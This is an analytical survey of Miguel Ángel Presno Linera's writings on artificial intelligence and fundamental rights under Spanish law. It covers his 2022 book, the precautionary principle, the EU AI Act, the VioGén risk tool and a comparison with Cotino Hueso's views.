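The second chapter devotes about sixty pages to the rights that AI affects. Privacy, image, data protection and the secrecy of communications get the most space, followed by personal liberty and fair trial. Presno Linera then deals with free expression, assembly and strikes, discrimination, elections and referendums, and access to social benefits. Elections, on which he had spent much of his career, get about seven pages.

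The second chapter expands a single paragraph of the article. In that paragraph he listed the affected rights in nearly the same order, citing a 2018 Council of Europe study on algorithms and human rights, before turning to the general theory.

The third chapter, about fifty pages long, is an expanded version of the article. It keeps the article's order: the two dimensions of rights, their holders, the parties they bind, their object, their content and their guarantees. Presno Linera added a section on human dignity and the free development of personality. He also removed the question marks from a heading that, in the article, had referred to the "social, democratic and ¿digital?" state under the rule of law. The university's abstract of *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* is more tentative and qualifies "digital" with "we could say".

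He therefore wrote up the theory before the survey of particular rights, although the survey comes first in the book. Starting with the theory matches the interest he had declared in the article, where the survey was only an introduction. A book for a wider debate needed more examples, which he gave in the second chapter.

Sources differ on the book's publication year. A Chilean library catalogue dates both the electronic and printed versions of *Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2023) to 2023. But the electronic edition's title page gives 2022, as does a review in the journal *Derechos y Libertades*, *Miguel Ángel Presno Linera, Derechos fundamentales e inteligencia artificial* (2023). The acknowledgements also support the earlier date, since Presno Linera mentions the foundation's twenty years of existence. The cataloguer viewed the file on a commercial e-book platform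 in December 2023 and may have recorded the year the platform added it.

Presno Linera and Tudela appeared together at an event in Zaragoza on 21 June 2023, at the Aljafería palace, the seat of the Cortes. The programme by the Justicia de Aragón (2023), the regional ombudsman, scheduled Tudela to help open the session and Presno Linera to give a talk 45 minutes later with the same title as the book.

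## What he has argued about artificial intelligence and rights

In the 2022 article, Presno Linera asks for legal rules on developing, deploying and using AI. He calls this the main challenge AI poses for the rule of law. His reason is that a person who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm can't enforce ethical principles in court.

### Binding law and precaution

Spain already had some binding rules. Its 2018 organic law on data protection, for example, covers the right to be forgotten online and employees' right to disconnect from work. Presno Linera wanted parliament to add rules on who is responsible for harm, how people can challenge a decision made by an AI system, and how the armed forces may use the technology. He contrasts Spain's non-binding Digital Rights Charter with Portugal's Law 27/2021, which also opens algorithmic decisions to audit. But the Portuguese law grants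 both the audit and the right to appeal only "in the terms provided by law", which leaves much of the detail to other legislation, so the two texts are closer on this point than his contrast suggests.

Presno Linera argues that Spain must regulate an AI application by organic law whenever it affects who holds a fundamental right, the basic powers the right gives, its limits, or the guarantees that protect it from public authorities. On that test, a statute letting police scan faces in the street would have to be an organic law. Like the European Parliament, he would make the rules stricter for riskier systems, so a low-risk system might only have to be transparent to its users.

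He argues for regulating early on the basis of the precautionary principle. As the European Commission explained in 2000, the principle applies when someone has identified a possible danger but scientists can't yet establish how serious it is. He finds the principle in Article 18.4 of the Constitution, the clause on computing. This is a generous reading, since the clause doesn't mention scientific uncertainty.

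Precaution can also cause harm, because a hospital that waits for certainty about a diagnostic system may miss tumours the system would have found. The Commission therefore required authorities to weigh the consequences of doing nothing and to revise their measures as evidence comes in. Presno Linera set out these conditions a year later in *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea* (Presno Linera, 2023), an article on the draft AI Act.

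Presno Linera mentions but does not answer a rival view from Daniel García San José, who argues that international rules on AI, like those on embryo research, should move beyond the distinction between binding and non-binding law. This argument deserves a reply, because a state that would never sign a strict treaty may still follow a recommendation.

Presno Linera also insists that courts must be able to review administrative decisions that rely on AI. His example is the Spanish tax agency, which promised in its 2020–2023 plan to finish automating its procedures. The agency expected to treat taxpayers more uniformly and reduce fraud, but uniform treatment also means that a single mistake can affect every taxpayer in the same position.

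### Old claims and new duties

The article's central argument is that AI affects the two dimensions of rights differently. Presno Linera holds that AI, "at least in its current state", doesn't essentially change the subjective dimension. People have the same claims as before, and AI may give them better means of using their rights. But it deeply affects the objective dimension, because public authorities have to do more to protect the same rights.

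His example is STC 76/2019, the judgment on parties' collection of political data. The Constitutional Court objected that parliament had not specified for what purpose parties could collect the data, on what conditions, or with what safeguards. It treated these as three separate breaches of the right to data protection, which only parliament could correct. Presno Linera concludes that parliament has a general duty to adapt its protection to the kind of data at stake, with stricter conditions and specific safeguards where necessary.

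The judgment also shows the weakness of relying on the objective dimension. The court could strike out a permission that lacked safeguards, but it couldn't write the safeguards itself. It annulled only the first paragraph of the provision and left in place the second, which lets parties use personal data from websites and other public sources during an election period.

Presno Linera derives other duties in the same way. He wants developers to build in special protection for children, as well as carry out the impact assessments that the European Parliament had called for. He also argues that employers should tell staff before using AI on them, and that consumers should know when they are dealing with a machine, be able to ask for human review, and have some defence against personalised prices.

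His claim about the subjective dimension is harder to reconcile with what he says later about personal data. Someone may agree to share two or three trivial facts, which a company then combines with a much larger set to produce new information the person could not have foreseen. He calls this new information "baby data". People who don't know about this processing can't inspect, correct or delete the data, so he concludes that they have no real fundamental right. That seems to seriously damage the subjective dimension. He could reply that the legal claim is intact and only the means of exercising it have failed, but that would do little to help the person concerned.

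### Could a robot hold rights?

Presno Linera approaches the subject of robots by considering people with implants. Neil Harbisson, an artist with an electronic eye attached to his head, had trouble renewing his British passport in 2004 because of the device. He argued that it was part of his body, and the authorities eventually accepted a photograph that showed it. Presno Linera thinks it is clear that people like Harbisson still have fundamental rights, however much technology they add to their bodies.

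For robots themselves he turns to David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology. Gunkel separates whether robots can have rights from whether they should, which gives four positions:

- They can't and shouldn't, because machines will never be capable of being full legal subjects.
- They can and should. Present machines don't qualify, but the question will make sense once they gain new capacities.
- They can but shouldn't. Engineers could build a machine that met the requirements, but that wouldn't make it necessary or desirable.
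- They can't but should. Robots lack the relevant capacities, but people ought to give them some moral or even legal status anyway.

Presno Linera uses this scheme to interpret a change in the European Parliament's position, which he sees as a move from "can and should" to "can but should not". In February 2017, Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most complex autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. In its 2020 resolution on civil liability, it no longer saw the need for this, because harm almost always results from someone having built, deployed or interfered with the system, and the law can hold those people liable.

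The two resolutions only partly support this reading. Both dealt with who pays for damage, and the 2017 idea of an electronic person was mainly a way of making a robot itself liable. The Parliament could drop it because ordinary liability rules worked well enough, without taking a view on whether a machine could deserve rights.

Presno Linera concludes that, under current Spanish law, robots are not equivalent to human beings and can't hold fundamental rights on that basis. He then considers whether they could hold rights as companies and associations do, which have legal personality without being human. The Constitutional Court grants such bodies only the rights that suit their nature. It has recognised a company's rights to honour and to the inviolability of its premises, but not to privacy, and nobody suggests that a company has a right to life or to vote. So even if parliament made a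 robot a legal person, lawyers would still have to work out which rights suited its nature.

The law can also protect a being without giving it rights, as it does with animals. Germany put animal protection into its constitution in 2002, and Spain's Civil Code has described animals as sentient living beings since a 2021 reform. Presno Linera mentions both but doesn't propose a similar status for robots.

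### What the rights cover and how to defend them

AI also increases the number of parties bound by rights. Presno Linera stresses that an authority can't escape its duties by hiring a private contractor, and that developers, deployers and users should each be responsible for their part, including what they fail to do.

The last sections of the article apply the remaining elements of the general theory. Under the object of a right, he asks which protected conduct AI endangers. Police could use software that predicts protests to detain people before they gather, which would make the freedom of assembly meaningless. Facial analysis programs often mistake the sex of darker-skinned women but rarely that of lighter-skinned men. He concedes that human officials are biased too, but one system can apply the same bias to a great many people, without the social controls that restrain human behaviour.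 He also cites the European Parliament's view that people have a right not to be identified unless the law requires it for a compelling public interest.

He would narrow one right, the constitutional guarantee of access to public employment on equal terms. He thinks it might not cover a candidate with artificially enhanced memory or concentration, who would have an advantage over the others, unless everyone could obtain the same enhancements and the rules of the competition allowed them. He doesn't discuss implants that correct a disability. Excluding their users would create the inequality he wants to prevent.

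He describes three ways of adapting the content of rights to these dangers. The law can extend a permission, letting people use AI to speak, assemble and demonstrate. It can prohibit practices, such as real-time facial recognition in public places (with narrow exceptions) and official decisions about someone's liberty that rest only on automated processing. Or it can require the state to provide something, such as a specific and especially protective law for data on political opinions.

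He relies largely on existing institutions to guarantee rights: ombudsmen, the Spanish data protection agency, and the courts. Someone whose fundamental rights have been violated can use a fast, preferential court procedure and, for most of these rights, ultimately apply to the Constitutional Court for *amparo*, its remedy for individual violations. He also includes the national supervisory authority in the draft AI Act. Victims can use all these remedies only if they find out that an AI system played a part, so the remedies depend heavily on the transparency rules he asks for earlier.

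### The AI Act

When he wrote the 2023 article, Presno Linera was part of a project funded by Spain's science ministry on AI and the social and democratic state. He treats the Act's approach, in which obligations increase with risk, as a concrete application of the precautionary principle.

The Commission had proposed four prohibitions in 2021. In June 2023 the European Parliament raised the number to nine and removed every exception to the ban on real-time biometric identification in public places. Presno Linera doubted that this strict version would survive. He also thought governments were unlikely to give up predictive policing, which the Parliament wanted to ban.

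He was right about both. The Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, lets police use real-time facial recognition for limited purposes, such as finding missing people. It bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

His main example of a tool that Spain would not abandon is VioGén, which police use to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. By 30 September 2023 it had assessed 770,944 cases, of which 81,319 were still active. He points out that it was not strictly AI, because it applied a fixed statistical model and didn't learn from data, although the interior ministry had hinted at adding a learning algorithm.

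He assesses whether VioGén is proportionate, weighing the alleged aggressor's rights against the woman's. He finds the system suitable because the police measures are tied to the risk detected. It also seems necessary, since no milder tool appears to protect women as well. And it seems balanced, because its predictions apply only for a short time and specialists supervise them. But his conclusion is provisional until the ministry reveals how much weight each kind of data has.

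The test leaves out the more dangerous error, which is underrating a case, because the woman may then lose her life. About 83% of the active cases were rated as low risk or no risk. His figures give the number of assessments but not how many attacks the system predicted or prevented. A full evaluation would need those results as well as the formula.

Presno Linera considers foundation models the most important addition to the draft. These models, like those behind ChatGPT, are trained on huge amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The Commission's 2021 text did not mention them. The omission shows how hard it is to take precautions in this field, since legislators have to identify a danger before they can guard against it.

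He also asks whether the Act will have a "Brussels effect", legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules through the market. Companies that sell in Europe often find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, and then press their own governments to adopt it. Bradford doubted that this would happen with AI. Presno Linera expects some influence abroad and cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Chinese legislation and a Brazilian bill. His evidence is weaker now because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The general Chinese "law" of August 2023 was also a model text drafted by academics. The Brazilian bill is his best example, because Brazil's data protection authority called it similar to the European proposal.

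The Act influenced Spain before it was passed. The government approved the statute of a national AI supervision agency in August 2023 and set up a test scheme for companies in November. The scheme excluded only the practices on the Commission's list of prohibitions, not the additional ones on the Parliament's longer list.

### The 2025 survey and a different view

Presno Linera returned to the general theory in his answers to *Encuesta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales* (Aba, Balaguer and colleagues, 2025). He still expected no substantial constitutional change in the object or content of rights, and still saw the transformation in their objective dimension. But he could now cite binding law for some of the duties, including Article 27 of the AI Act, on assessing the impact of high-risk systems on fundamental rights.

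He wrote more about the workplace than he had in 2022. AI makes it possible for employers to infer an employee's emotional state or predict who will join a strike. The Act prohibits inferring emotions in the workplace, with some exceptions, and a 2024 directive protects people who work through digital platforms. He cites Adrián Todolí, who argues that the protection should extend to every company that uses algorithms to control its staff or make decisions about them.

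His most specific proposals concern elections. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of interference through TikTok and other platforms. Presno Linera treats the case cautiously, as an example of what AI could do "at least in theory". He wants Spain's electoral law to state which uses of AI are lawful in a campaign, which are offences, and what powers the electoral authorities have. In 2022, after a social network suspended a party's account in mid-campaign, Spain's Supreme Court complained that the rules on those powers were unsatisfactory and too few.

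Both reviews of his 2022 book came from Oviedo, so they are weak evidence of how lawyers elsewhere judged the theory. A better test is to compare his answers with those of his former co-editor, published separately as Cotino Hueso (2025), in *Encuesta*. Both men rely on the objective dimension of fundamental rights, but Cotino Hueso thinks lawyers must go beyond the traditional idea of a right as an individual's claim, because AI often harms groups or society as a whole. He compares this "social damage" to environmental damage. For instance, a recommendation algorithm may make public debate more hostile without harming any one user enough to justify a lawsuit.

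Presno Linera's theory can cover such a case through parliament's duties under the objective dimension. If parliament does nothing, the court remedies he described in 2022 are open to a person who is directly affected or has a legitimate interest, whereas Cotino Hueso wants stronger collective actions and a role for civil society in assessing systems. Cotino Hueso also argues that Spain's AI agency, whose early creation Presno Linera had noted in 2023, lacks the independence it needs given how closely its work relates to fundamental rights.

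They disagree less about adding rights to the Constitution. In 2022 Presno Linera cited "neurorights", which Chile had begun adding to its constitution the year before, as an example of the changes technology might require. Cotino Hueso considers the Chilean reform more noise than substance. He thinks freedom of thought, physical and moral integrity, and privacy already protect the same things in Spain, as long as parliament and the courts adapt them.

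Cotino Hueso reinforces the 2022 argument about the need for good statutes. Courts in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Slovakia and Wales have stopped authorities from using automated systems because the law behind them was inadequate. He warns that the AI Act doesn't provide that legal basis, since it regulates high-risk systems without authorising any particular authority to use them. He thinks Spain's tax and social security bodies already process data on a massive scale with far weaker safeguards than some that foreign courts have rejected. Spain would therefore still need its own legislation, and by Presno Linera's test some of it would have to be organic laws.
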